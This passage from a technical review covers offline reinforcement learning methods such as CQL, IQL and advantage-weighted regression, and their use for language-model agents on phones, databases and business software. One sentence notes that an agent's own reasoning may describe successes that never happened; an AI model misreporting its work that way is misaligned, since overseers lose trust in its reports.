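The preferred action is now to query the reviews. Its value of 0.84 is too high, but the Bellman loss corrects it. If the targets for the two logged actions are still 0.6 and 0.4, a step of 0.5 on the Bellman loss lowers 0.84 to 0.75 and leaves 0.37 almost unchanged. The outdated column never appears in the log, so it has no target to offset the penalty, and further penalty steps keep lowering its value.

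The pull towards the targets does not fully restore the logged values. With α = 1 and the targets held fixed, the logged values settle at about 0.73 and −0.11 once the unlogged value has fallen far enough not to matter. CQL therefore does not underestimate every action. Kumar and colleagues instead prove that if α is large enough and the policy changes slowly, CQL's average estimate for the actions the policy takes will not exceed their true average value. The α required shrinks as the log grows. On three logs from a hopping robot, CQL's predictions were 7 to 43 points below the true return. Predictions from a simpler version, without the term that raises logged values, were 23 to 157 points below.

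This distortion matters when the less common action is the better one. Suppose the targets are reversed, so that querying the reviews is worth 0.4 and answering immediately is worth 0.6. With α = 1, the learned values settle at about 0.57 and −0.09, so the agent still prefers to query the reviews. With α = 0.1, they settle at 0.44 and 0.45, so it slightly prefers to answer immediately. Too much conservatism thus makes the agent imitate whatever the earlier assistant usually did.

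Kumar and colleagues make the connection exact for a close relative of this loss. It selects the policy with the highest return in the logged data minus a penalty for departing from the log:

D(π, π_log) = Σₐ π(a | s) · ( π(a | s)/π_log(a | s) − 1 )

A policy that copies the log exactly has a penalty of 0. The penalty is 0.25 for always querying the reviews, 4 for always answering immediately, and infinite for any use of the outdated column. Penalizing values therefore also limits how far the policy departs from the log.

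Later work tries to reduce the excess pessimism. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces the one-step Bellman target with one that uses several consecutive logged steps. The resulting values lie closer to those of the policy that produced the log, so the learner needs less added pessimism. Kim and Oh prove that their method performs at least as well as that policy, and it outperformed one-step methods on D4RL, a standard set of offline tests with simulated robots.

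### Constraining the policy instead

A KL penalty discourages the policy itself from moving away from the log. The learner maximises the expected Q-value minus β times KL(π‖π_log), and the best policy in each situation is then:

π(a | s) ∝ π_log(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a)/β )

An action that never appears in the log gets zero probability, however high its value. But the learner has to estimate π_log. If that estimate gives the outdated column a probability of just 1%, and β is 0.1, the new policy uses the column about 20% of the time, because the penalty does not correct the column's value of 0.9. Kumar and colleagues consider this reliance on an estimated policy a weakness, particularly when the log mixes several sources.

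*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) describes how to get a policy of the same form through supervised learning. The learner imitates logged actions, weighting each by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage, calculated from the logged returns. This method needs no values for unlogged actions. In the reversed example, where answering immediately is better but makes up only 20% of the log, a β of 0.1 raises its probability to 65%, while a β of 1 raises it to only 23%, close to plain imitation.

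Implicit Q-learning (IQL) removes the risky maximum from value training altogether. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a second network, V(s), to estimate the value of the better logged actions in each situation. The two losses are:

L_V = average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

L_Q = average of ( r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) )²

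The indicator 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, the first loss makes V the average, which is 0.56 for logged values of 0.6 and 0.4 with shares of 80% and 20%. With τ = 0.9, an action better than V counts nine times as much as one equally far below it, and V rises to 0.595. Statisticians call V an expectile of the logged values. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the best logged value, 0.6. The calculation uses only logged values, so the outdated column's 0.9 doesn't affect V.

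The separate V network also keeps luck from inflating the value estimate. If the same query sometimes led to an easy question and sometimes to a hard one, an expectile taken directly over the outcomes would credit the query with its luckiest result. IQL first averages over outcomes in Q, then takes the expectile only across actions. It then trains a policy by advantage-weighted regression, which reintroduces a constraint on the policy, but this policy doesn't affect the values.

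Another approach lowers the predicted reward wherever the learner has little evidence. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, r̂ − λu, where r̂ is the reward predicted by a learned model of the environment, u is the uncertainty of that prediction and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the outdated column has a predicted reward of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.5, a λ of 1 lowers its reward to 0.4, below that of the best logged action. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the predictions are unreliable. Kumar and colleagues thought earlier methods of this kind had performed poorly offline because their uncertainty estimates did not meet this condition.

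| Method | What it constrains | How |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | Values | Lowers the values of actions that are rare or absent in the log |
| Uncertainty penalty | Values, through the reward | Subtracts an amount that grows with uncertainty |
| KL penalty | Policy | Penalises divergence from the logged policy |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Policy | Imitates logged actions, with more weight on the better ones |
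| IQL | Policy, after value training | Computes values from logged actions only, then uses advantage-weighted regression |

Kostrikov and colleagues found little difference between IQL and CQL on nine robot-walking logs, with total scores of 692 and 699. On six maze tasks, IQL scored 378 in total, CQL 304 and plain imitation 100. The four larger mazes had few or no near-optimal attempts to copy, and imitation scored zero on all of them. Success there required stitching together parts of different attempts, which probably explains why methods that carry values back over many steps did much better.

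Nearly all of this evidence comes from robotics and control. The tasks are simulated walking, mazes, a kitchen and a robotic hand, plus five Atari games in Kumar and colleagues' tests. An action in these tasks is usually a short list of joint movements, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. The learners also started without the general knowledge of a pretrained language model. Later work applies the same ideas to language, as in Implicit Language Q-Learning, and to the coordinators of agents, in HarnessMDP, but the earlier results are weak evidence about how well the ideas work in either setting.

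### What the log has to contain

Conservatism keeps the agent close to what the log supports, but it cannot add to that support. Its penalty discourages anything the log lacks, such as dividing electronics prices by 100. Stitching can produce a whole strategy that nobody logged, provided that the log contains all the parts. In a small maze, Kostrikov and colleagues gave IQL one optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of random moves, and it recovered values close to the optimal ones. If no trajectory had come near the goal, IQL would have had no goal reward to propagate to earlier states. Levine and colleagues treat exploration as outside the scope of offline learning and assume that the data covers the high-reward parts of the problem.

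Theorists measure this with a concentrability coefficient, which describes how well the log covers the situations that a target policy would reach. A common version takes the largest ratio between how often the target policy would make a given choice in a given situation and how often that pair appears in the log. If a good policy would spend 10% of its steps on a kind of query that makes up 0.1% of the log, the coefficient is at least 100. If the log lacks that query altogether, the coefficient is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rough template for the amount of data needed:

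N ≈ coverage × complexity × poly(H) × (1/ε²) × log(1/δ)

Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding that shortfall. The coverage factor is 1 for an agent that explores online and grows with the concentrability coefficient for one that learns offline. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions, even with unlimited data of the same kind. Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and collecting more data if coverage is poor.

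A log's size and success rate are therefore poor guides to its usefulness. Suppose a company keeps only the conversations in which its assistant gave the right answer, each with a final reward of 1. With γ = 1, a network that assigns a value of 1 to every action, including those that would fail, has zero Bellman loss. CQL can then separate logged from unlogged actions only through its penalty. In IQL and advantage-weighted regression, every advantage is zero, so every logged action gets the same weight. All three methods reduce to some form of imitation. If the reward also depends on how many queries the assistant used, the methods can still compare better and worse successes, but the log has no failures to learn from.

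A log without failures also contains few examples of recovery. Levine and colleagues consider a learner that is given the optimal action for every logged situation and errs with probability ε in situations like those in the log. Over an attempt of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes is H²ε, up to a constant factor, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. If the learner is also given the optimal actions for situations it reaches itself, the bound falls to Hε. With 15 steps and a 1% error rate, these bounds are 2.25 and 0.15 mistakes. A successful conversation that includes a wrong query and its correction may therefore be more useful than a flawless one.

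Direct evidence on the value of failures is thin. The closest comparison in Kumar and colleagues' results is between logs from an expert policy and logs that mix expert with random behaviour:

| Robot | Imitation, expert log | CQL, expert log | Imitation, mixed log | CQL, mixed log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 107.0 | 104.8 | 1.3 | 92.5 |
| Hopper | 109.0 | 109.9 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2D | 125.7 | 153.9 | 0.7 | 91.1 |

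CQL scored well without failures in its logs, and on two of the three robots it scored higher when the logs left out the random behaviour. But on the expert logs, it clearly beat imitation only on Walker2D. On the mixed logs, it used the rewards to separate good behaviour from bad, while imitation copied both. These robots receive rewards throughout an attempt, so rewards vary more even in the expert logs than in a set of conversations that all score 1.

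### When an offline-trained agent starts learning online

The obvious remedy for poor coverage is to let the agent make new attempts after offline training. Over a million steps of online training on the six maze tasks, Kostrikov and colleagues' IQL agent improved its total score from 370 to 474. But the transition can also destroy what the agent has learned. On one medium-sized maze, CQL's score fell from 23 to zero.

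As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the log covered poorly, where the critic's estimates are unreliable. Those estimates can steer the policy towards bad actions before the new data corrects them. Conservatism can also make the estimates too low. Suppose a good action is worth 0.8 but offline training has lowered its estimated value to 0.3. If the agent then tries a mediocre action and earns 0.5, the update will favour the mediocre action. Cal-QL, a variant of CQL, uses reference values to keep the estimates on a realistic scale.

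In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of logged data and conservatism in CQL experiments. When online training no longer included logged data, performance often fell sharply at the start. Keeping the full CQL penalty during online training tended to limit final performance, and removing it gave equal or better final performance on all four tasks. The team then tried to prevent the early fall by updating the critic more often, collecting some data before the first update, and penalising changes to the critic. None of these worked consistently. Penalising changes to the critic did slow them, but performance still collapsed, so stabilising the critic is probably not enough.

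Their own method, ANCHOR, constrains the policy. It adds a KL penalty towards the offline-trained policy, reduces it steadily to zero, and keeps a small part of the CQL penalty on the critic. The weight of the KL penalty at online step t is:

βₜ = β₀ · max(1 − t/T, 0)

Here T is the number of steps over which the penalty disappears. Across six robot tasks, ANCHOR had the highest average final success rate and much smaller early drops. A constant penalty also prevented early drops but could hold back later improvement. ANCHOR helped most when the offline policy was already good. It brought no improvement on a harder maze or on a task where the offline policy almost never succeeded.

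*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in methods that keep a separate model of the logged behaviour. If that model keeps training after the log is gone, it fits the agent's narrow recent experience instead, and the range of actions available for exploration shrinks. Freezing the model improved online learning for three algorithms across seven groups of tasks. ANCHOR also keeps a fixed record of the offline behaviour, but gradually stops using it.

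Keeping the logged data does not always prevent the drop. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) drew half of each online training batch from the log, and existing methods still lost performance on several tasks. Larger logs did not solve the problem either, even when they held enough data to learn an optimal policy. To look for a cause, de Lara and Shkurti tested mixtures of the weights from before and after online training. In two tasks where performance had dropped, the mixtures from every existing method also did worse than the starting policy. This suggests that a region of poor policies separates the two solutions. The mixtures lie on a straight line between the two sets of weights, but training need not follow that line, so the test supports this explanation without proving it.

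SMAC changes the offline stage so that online training can improve the agent without first making it worse. It trains the critic so that the small changes to an action that raise its value are also the ones that make it more typical of successful logged attempts. The resulting agents moved to online training with no drop in performance on any of the six tasks. However, the method relies on small changes to an action, which are natural for a joint angle but have no direct equivalent for a token or a tool call.

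*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the right remedy depends on whether the offline-trained policy or the behaviour in the dataset performs better, since there is little point in protecting a policy that is worse than the attempts it learned from. The remedy also depends on whether the task has changed. In the experiments of *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, pessimistic policies did better when the online task matched the logged data, and optimistic ones did better when the rewards and the environment's behaviour had shifted. The paper's system therefore trains a range of policies offline and chooses among them during online learning. In the database test, a pessimistic policy would tend to keep querying the old price column even after the new one appears.

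## How well does offline training work for language-model agents?

In most published tests, offline training improves a language-model agent more than training it to imitate the successful attempts in the same log. It tends to improve the agent less than training on fresh attempts, although good data or a better loss function can close much of that gap. Researchers must also decide what counts as an action for a language model, a question that did not arise in the robot experiments.

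### Tokens or turns

GPT-2, the small model used in several early experiments, chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and a database query might take 64 tokens. A designer can treat either each token or the whole query as a single action.

When each token is an action, a network can output a value for every token in the vocabulary at once, so the sum over all actions in CQL's penalty takes little compute. But 15 queries of 64 tokens make 960 actions, and the only reward comes after the last one. The Bellman target passes value back one action at a time, so errors can build up over many steps. When each turn is an action, value has to pass back through only 15 steps, but there are more than 10³⁰⁰ possible 64-token queries, so no program can list them all to find the best one.

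Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) report in *ArCHer* that one token-level method took more than ten days to converge on a task where imitation took less than one day. They also derive a worst-case bound on the error in estimated advantages. The bound is γ√L times larger for a token-level critic, where L is the maximum length of a turn. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, it is 7.6 times larger.

### Values for tokens

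The token-level method was Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), which Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. ILQL trains one copy of GPT-2 to imitate the log. It trains another to predict Q and V at every token, with the same expectile loss as implicit Q-learning. To generate text, it uses the values to shift the imitation model's probabilities:

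π(a | h) ∝ π_log(a | h) · exp( β·(Q(h, a) − V(h)) )

Here h is the text so far, and a larger β gives the Q-values more influence. Suppose the imitation model is about to name a column. It gives the outdated price column a probability of 0.8 and the current one 0.2, while their learned Q-values are 0.4 and 0.8, respectively. With β = 4, the probability of the current column rises from 0.2 to 0.55.

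A value that is far too high can still make a rare token likely, as with a KL penalty alone, so Snell and colleagues add a small CQL penalty. At the token level, this penalty is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of supervised training, applied to the Q-values.

The main test was a game in which the agent asks questions about a hidden image and loses a point for every turn in which a program still can't identify the image from the dialogue. The logged human questions already suited this goal, and ILQL scored −5.21, no better than the −5.07 of filtered imitation, which is supervised training on only the best logged attempts. Snell and colleagues then deducted two points for every question that drew a "yes" or "no" answer, as many logged questions did. ILQL now scored −5.57, a token-level CQL −7.32, filtered imitation −7.48 and plain imitation −10.85. Learned values helped when the logged behaviour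 was poor by the new reward, but they roughly doubled the training time and required a second network during generation.

### A critic for turns

ArCHer trains at two levels. A critic learns the value of whole turns from stored attempts, using Bellman targets. The policy then writes new turns for the stored situations, the critic scores each one, and a policy-gradient update treats that score as the reward at the end of the turn. Updating the policy requires no contact with the environment because the critic supplies the reward.

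ArCHer is best known for an online result. In Twenty Questions, where the agent has 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden word, it reached a given level with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. Its offline results are more modest. The agent loses a point for each question until it guesses the word, so −20 is the lowest possible score:

| Critic | Policy update | Average return |
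|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | Advantage-weighted regression | −14.1 |
| Ordinary value estimates | Advantage-weighted regression | −14.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Policy gradient plus imitation | −15.3 |
| None | Filtered imitation | −15.4 |
| None | Imitation | −16.8 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Policy gradient | −20 |

The best offline version needed 1.3 fewer questions than filtered imitation. Replacing its critic with a less cautious one lowered the score by 0.4 points, while replacing its policy update with a plain policy gradient lowered it by 5.9 and produced an agent that essentially never found the word. In this test, keeping the policy close to the logged data mattered much more than the choice of critic.

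Some agent researchers later scaled up the turn-level critic. Most later work on single answers dropped the critic and used GRPO or methods that compare pairs of answers.

### Controlling a phone from logged attempts

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, trained a turn-level critic for an agent that operates an Android phone. The agent sees a screenshot and outputs a command, such as a click at particular coordinates. The logs contained 1,296 attempts at shopping tasks and 1,008 at general tasks, all by an earlier, weaker agent.

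The critic was a model that reads both images and text. Such models describe a screen well but often can't tell what a click will do to it. A critic built directly on one tends to give every action on a screen nearly the same value, which makes it useless for choosing between them. Digi-Q deals with this in stages:

1. It trains the model to predict whether an action will noticeably change the screen. The labels come from comparing the screenshots before and after each logged action, so nobody has to write them.
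2. It freezes the model and trains a small network on top, about 1% of the parameters, to predict Q-values from Bellman targets.
3. For each logged screen, it samples 16 actions from a model that imitates the log. The policy learns to imitate the one with the highest Q-value, provided that value exceeds the average for the situation.

The last stage, best-of-N training with N = 16, is conservative without an explicit penalty. If the imitation model gives an action a probability of 5%, the action has a 56% chance of appearing among the 16 samples. At a probability of 0.1%, the chance is only 1.6%, so the critic has few chances to overrate actions with little support in the log.

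| Method | General tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL, offline | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q, offline | 71.2% | 58.0% |
| DigiRL, online | 74.5% | 57.3% |

Digi-Q, trained offline, beat filtered imitation by 14 to 17 points. It also roughly matched DigiRL with live practice, an earlier method whose critic estimates the value of situations but not of individual actions. Because the online and offline results come from different algorithms, we can't tell from them how much Digi-Q itself would have gained from fresh attempts.

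Every part of the method seems to have been necessary. On the shopping tasks, the agent that produced the log succeeded 25.0% of the time. Digi-Q reached only 31.9% without the first stage. It reached 37.5% when the critic learned from final outcomes instead of Bellman targets, and also when the full critic was paired with a policy-gradient update. With advantage-weighted regression it scored 19.4%, below the agent that produced the log, which Bai and colleagues attribute to excessive conservatism. Advantage-weighted regression was the best policy update in ArCHer's offline test, so no single update looks like a safe default for language-model agents.

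### Learning from tasks that nobody set

Digi-Q relied on another model to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. Success is harder to judge in business software, where it may depend on the state of many linked pages or files. In *AgentBrew*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent without rewards, using a single batch of logged attempts.

AgentBrew's agent, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, first explored GitHub, the note-taking application Notion and the database system PostgreSQL. It then proposed tasks based on what it had found and attempted them, producing about 8,500 trajectories. Most of these failed at the original task. If the agent set out to list the overdue tasks on a new page and notify their owners, but only created the page, the trajectory is still a good example of how to create a page. AgentBrew removes the agent's own reasoning, which may describe successes that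 never happened, and has the model write a new instruction from the tool calls and their results.

Some steps in the trajectory will still be useless for the new task. AgentBrew gives each step a credit equal to the information it adds about the new instruction:

wₜ = log π_ref(instruction | steps up to t) − log π_ref(instruction | steps before t)

Here π_ref is the original model. Suppose the log-probability of the new instruction is −40 before any steps, and −32, −32, −33 and −12 after each of four steps. The credits are 8, 0, −1 and 21, which add up to the total gain of 28. AgentBrew replaces negative credits with zero and rescales the rest so that the largest is 2, giving step weights of 0.76, 0, 0 and 2. The agent then imitates the trajectory with these weights. AgentBrew has no critic, so it cannot combine parts of different attempts as Q-learning can.

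AgentBrew raised average accuracy across the applications from 9.5% to 18.2%. Rejection sampling, filtered imitation in which a language model chooses the successes, reached 12.3%, and imitating the whole log reached 10.3%. AgentBrew's accuracies on the individual applications average 19.8%, so one of the published figures is slightly wrong, but the ranking is the same either way.

The test was also small. The reported percentages are consistent with about 28 tasks each for GitHub and Notion and 21 for PostgreSQL. With those totals, AgentBrew completed one more task than rejection sampling on GitHub, one more on PostgreSQL and four more on Notion. The judge had rejected nearly every Notion trajectory, and the agent trained on the rest completed no Notion tasks. A partial-credit score is better evidence here, and it also favours AgentBrew, by 58.7 to 48.4.

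The same table includes larger models that were not trained on these applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44.8% of the tasks, GPT-5 50.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 57.1%. All three date from 2025. Replacing Qwen3-32B with any of them would have raised accuracy at least four times as much as training it did. AgentBrew is therefore most relevant to organisations that need a small model, perhaps to limit costs or to keep data on their own machines.

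Its credits also measure information rather than usefulness. Opening an existing page titled "Overdue tasks" might reveal a lot about the instruction without helping to complete it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may miss some causal effects. Still, the measure worked better than asking the model to score its own actions. On Notion, those scores led to 7.1% accuracy, compared with 10.7% when every action was weighted equally.

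### Fresh data or a better loss?

Comparisons of complete systems usually change the data and the loss together. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated them using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of answers to the same question:

L_DPO = −log σ( β·log[ π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β·log[ π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

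Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the better answer more strongly than the reference model π_ref does. DPO can use answers from any source, so the team could use the same loss throughout and change only how often the current model wrote new answers. Every run started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

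| Loss | New answers from the current model | Mathematics (Math500) | Instruction following (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO | Never (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | – |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO | Every update (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | Every update (online) | 58.1 | 75.2 |

On mathematics, moving DPO from offline to online added 5 points, while replacing online DPO with GRPO changed the result by 0.6, well within the margin of error. On instruction following, using fresh answers added 30 points and the choice of loss made a difference of 8, though the reward model's preference for long answers may have inflated these scores. On mathematics, generating new answers every 100 updates worked as well as generating them after every update. Some runs also updated the reference model along with the answers,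 so this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of freshness.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that the source of the trajectories often matters more than the form of the loss. Piskorz and colleagues' distillation experiments are a counterexample. Their best results averaged 72% when small models trained on their own fresh attempts and 73% when they trained on a larger teacher's attempts. The choice of loss made more difference. With KL divergence measured from teacher to student, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every setting, but in the other direction it ranged from 35% to 72%. Fresh attempts did help on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, although the advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

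The two sets of results are compatible because the fixed data differed so much. Lanchantin and colleagues trained offline on answers from the untrained model, labelled only as better or worse. Piskorz and colleagues used a stronger teacher model that had already learned the task and supplied a full set of probabilities at every token. Fresh data seems to matter most when the agent already performs better than the policy that produced the old data.

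When the data is fixed, a better loss can recover a good deal. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, studied a problem that arises when training on failures. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contain many correct steps, and lowering the probability of the whole solution lowers theirs too. Their starting point is an objective that at least limits the damage:

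J = average of R · π(y | x)^(1/|y|)

R is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and |y| is the solution's length in tokens. A failure has less effect on the update as its probability falls, but by then the shared steps may already have suffered. Future Policy Approximation (FPA) instead sets the size of each update using a forecast of where training is taking the policy:

π̂ ∝ π^(1+λ) · π_ref^(−λ)

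If training has lowered a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 and there is only one alternative token, setting λ to 2 gives a forecast probability of 0.23. Failures that contain the token then lose influence sooner.

Trained on the same logged solutions with each method, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 40.8% across seven mathematics benchmarks with supervised training, 46.3% with the basic objective, 47.9% with DPO and 51.8% with FPA. FPA's gain over the basic objective was much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 30.9% with FPA and 29.7% with the basic objective. FPA reached 73% on one benchmark in about three hours, including an hour to generate the data, while DAPO, an online relative of GRPO, took about 17 hours on the same hardware. This is good evidence that offline training can save time on mathematics, but writing a solution doesn't involve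 an environment that changes in response to what the model does.

### The agent's own history

For agents that act over many steps, part of the disadvantage of offline training comes from a mismatch in context, not from a lack of new experience. The context in ordinary step-by-step training contains an expert's earlier actions, but in use it contains the agent's own actions, including its mistakes.

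Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, reduced this mismatch using only logged expert trajectories. Their agent generates its own actions and reasoning, which stay in its context. If an action matches the expert's, the program shows the next logged screenshot. If not, the program first replaces the action with the expert's, with or without generated reasoning. Lu and colleagues call this semi-online training. Unlike the periodic refreshes in the DPO experiments, it requires no new attempts in a live environment.

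They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset in several ways, then tested it on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 live phone tasks:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| Imitation | 21.7% |
| Offline GRPO, with the expert's history in context | 15.7% |
| Semi-online, with the agent's own history in context | 30.4% |
| Imitation, then semi-online | 34.0% |

Semi-online training achieved nearly twice the success rate of offline GRPO without any live attempts. Keeping the agent's own history may not explain the whole gain, because the method also rewards actions for what happens at later steps. Keeping that history also improved evaluation. Across models, scores on a test that kept it while using logged tasks explained 93% of the variation in AndroidWorld scores, compared with 47% for a standard test that supplied the expert's history.

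A log of expert behaviour shows only the route the expert took, so other routes that would have worked count as mistakes. The same limitation applies to Zhou, Wang and colleagues' *SOLAR-RL* (2026), which builds practice trajectories from logged steps and rewards only the actions before the first mismatch with the log. Its agent completed 33.7% of AndroidWorld tasks after training on 15,000 logged trajectories. Two agents of similar size that used data from live environments completed 33.3% and 66.4%, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of live data.

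Other methods use a model to fill in what the log lacks. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) samples the agent's own next action at each point in an expert trajectory, so that the agent can learn from its likely mistakes. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), a language model predicts the results of the logged tool call and of a plausible alternative, and judges whether each would complete the task. It repeats the comparison five times to get a value for each choice. This could help where the model already understands the software. But the model would probably predict the wrong result for the misleading price column in the database test, since nothing in the column's name indicates the problem.

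### When logs are enough

Relying on logs makes the most sense when live attempts are expensive or impossible to undo. An agent that only reads a database can usually practise on a copy, but one that edits a company's Notion pages or GitHub repositories may run into charges and rate limits, and some of its mistakes will be permanent. A simulator avoids these problems but may not behave like the real application. Lyu and colleagues reused AgentBrew's data to train a 14-billion-parameter model, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 8.7% to 20.2%. A model of the same size trained online in synthetic environments completed 10.3%.

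The log also needs varied behaviour that at least partly succeeds. Digi-Q more than doubled the success rate of the weak agent that produced its shopping log, which is hard to explain by imitation alone. AgentBrew's partial-credit score on Notion rose from 67.1 to 70.1 when Lyu and colleagues added the worst quarter of the trajectories to the training data, because even poor attempts contained some useful actions. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), which used offline training for mathematics, cautions that the best examples in the data generally limit what a model can learn, and recommends offline training for models that are already strong.

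If an agent can make a few live attempts, the DPO results support collecting them in occasional batches. The agent could train on its existing log, make a round of supervised attempts with the updated model, and train again on the results. *Retaining by Doing* suggests that this might also limit forgetting, since data sampled only at the start of each pass through the training set appeared to give much of the protection of fully on-policy data.

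## Can a model learn by trial and error within its context?

An agent can also practise with frozen weights if its harness keeps a record of its attempts and their rewards in the context. Language models improve this way, sometimes by a lot. They are worse at trying options they know little about and at giving up an early belief that turns out to be wrong.

### Demonstrations and attempts

In-context learning usually means learning from demonstrations. For example, a developer puts a few database questions in the context, each with a correct query, and the model follows the pattern on a new question. In in-context reinforcement learning, the context holds queries that the model wrote itself, along with the reward each one earned. The model isn't given the right answer and has to find it by trial and error. The expected result is that performance rises as the context fills with experience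 of the task, which *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls in-context improvement.

Some networks are trained specifically to have this ability. In one approach, introduced in 2023, Laskin and colleagues recorded the whole training history of ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms, from clumsy early attempts to skilled late ones, and trained a network to predict each action from the history before it. The network did nearly as well as standard algorithms on new problems chosen so that the best policies from training would do badly. Another approach uses reinforcement learning on many tasks and shows the network its earlier attempts at the current one. Early versions worked only on tasks close to those in training, perhaps because the network was just recognising which training task it faced.

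The contexts used in training also matter. According to Moeini and colleagues, networks trained with expert demonstrations in their context often do much worse when the context holds mediocre attempts. Most of the experiments below use ordinary language models, and a program prompts them with a record of what they did.

### Learning labels from right and wrong

The simplest test is a contextual bandit, a problem in which each attempt is a single action with an immediate reward. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turned five text-classification datasets into contextual bandits. In Banking77, the model reads a bank customer's message and picks one of 77 categories. A program marks the guess only as right or wrong. The context then holds each earlier message, the model's guess and that feedback.

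The naive version kept every attempt in the context and barely learned. The fix was to keep only the successful attempts and to make the model's guesses more varied, so that it would find successes to keep. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, from 1 to 2 made the guesses more varied, but accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly. A steadier method left the temperature at 1 and made a new random selection of past successes for each message, including each one with a probability of 10%. With 200 successes on record, the model would see about 20 at a time.

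This method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 6.2% to 72.2% on Banking77. Across the five datasets, the two repaired versions raised the accuracy of Qwen and a similar Llama model by 29 to 74 points. The gains almost disappeared when Monea and colleagues removed or inverted the rewards, so they did not come merely from seeing more bank messages. Replacing the category names with meaningless labels slowed learning but did not stop it.

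Failures are a problem partly because they carry little information. If all 77 categories are equally likely, a correct guess identifies the right one and gives log₂ 77, or about 6.3 bits, while a wrong guess rules out only one category and gives about 0.02 bits. But this doesn't explain why the naive version did worse with failures than without them. The models may have been copying their own wrong answers. They also had to name a category without writing out any reasoning, so the result may not hold for agents that can think about an error before trying again.

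### Greediness and the gap between knowing and doing

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked at exploration more closely. Their model faces a row of coloured buttons, each with a different average payout and some random noise. It has 50 presses, and its context lists every button it has pressed and the reward. The standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, presses each button once and then picks the one with the highest score. A common version of the score is:

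score = average reward so far + √( 2·ln t / n )

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the agent has pressed the button being scored. After 12 presses, a button pressed ten times with an average reward of 0.5 scores 1.20. A button pressed twice with an average of 0.3 scores 1.88, so an agent using UCB presses it again, in case the two poor results were bad luck.

Google's Gemma 2 models behaved differently. With ten buttons, the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried 6.5 of them on average, and the 2-billion version tried four. The models did most of this exploration in the first ten presses and then settled on the best button found so far, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

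The smallest model also had a frequency bias. When its context showed one button pressed many times, it tended to press that button again even if the rewards were low. It chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. If the small models in the classification experiments had the same bias, it would help explain why a context full of wrong guesses hurt their performance so much.

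To see whether the largest model didn't know how to explore, Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and then act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. When it had identified the right button, it still pressed the best of the buttons already tried in 64% of cases and the right one in only about 24%. Schmied and colleagues later found similar biases in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These are all older models, and current ones may well explore better. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that a model's existing associations with the words describing its options are another source of bias.

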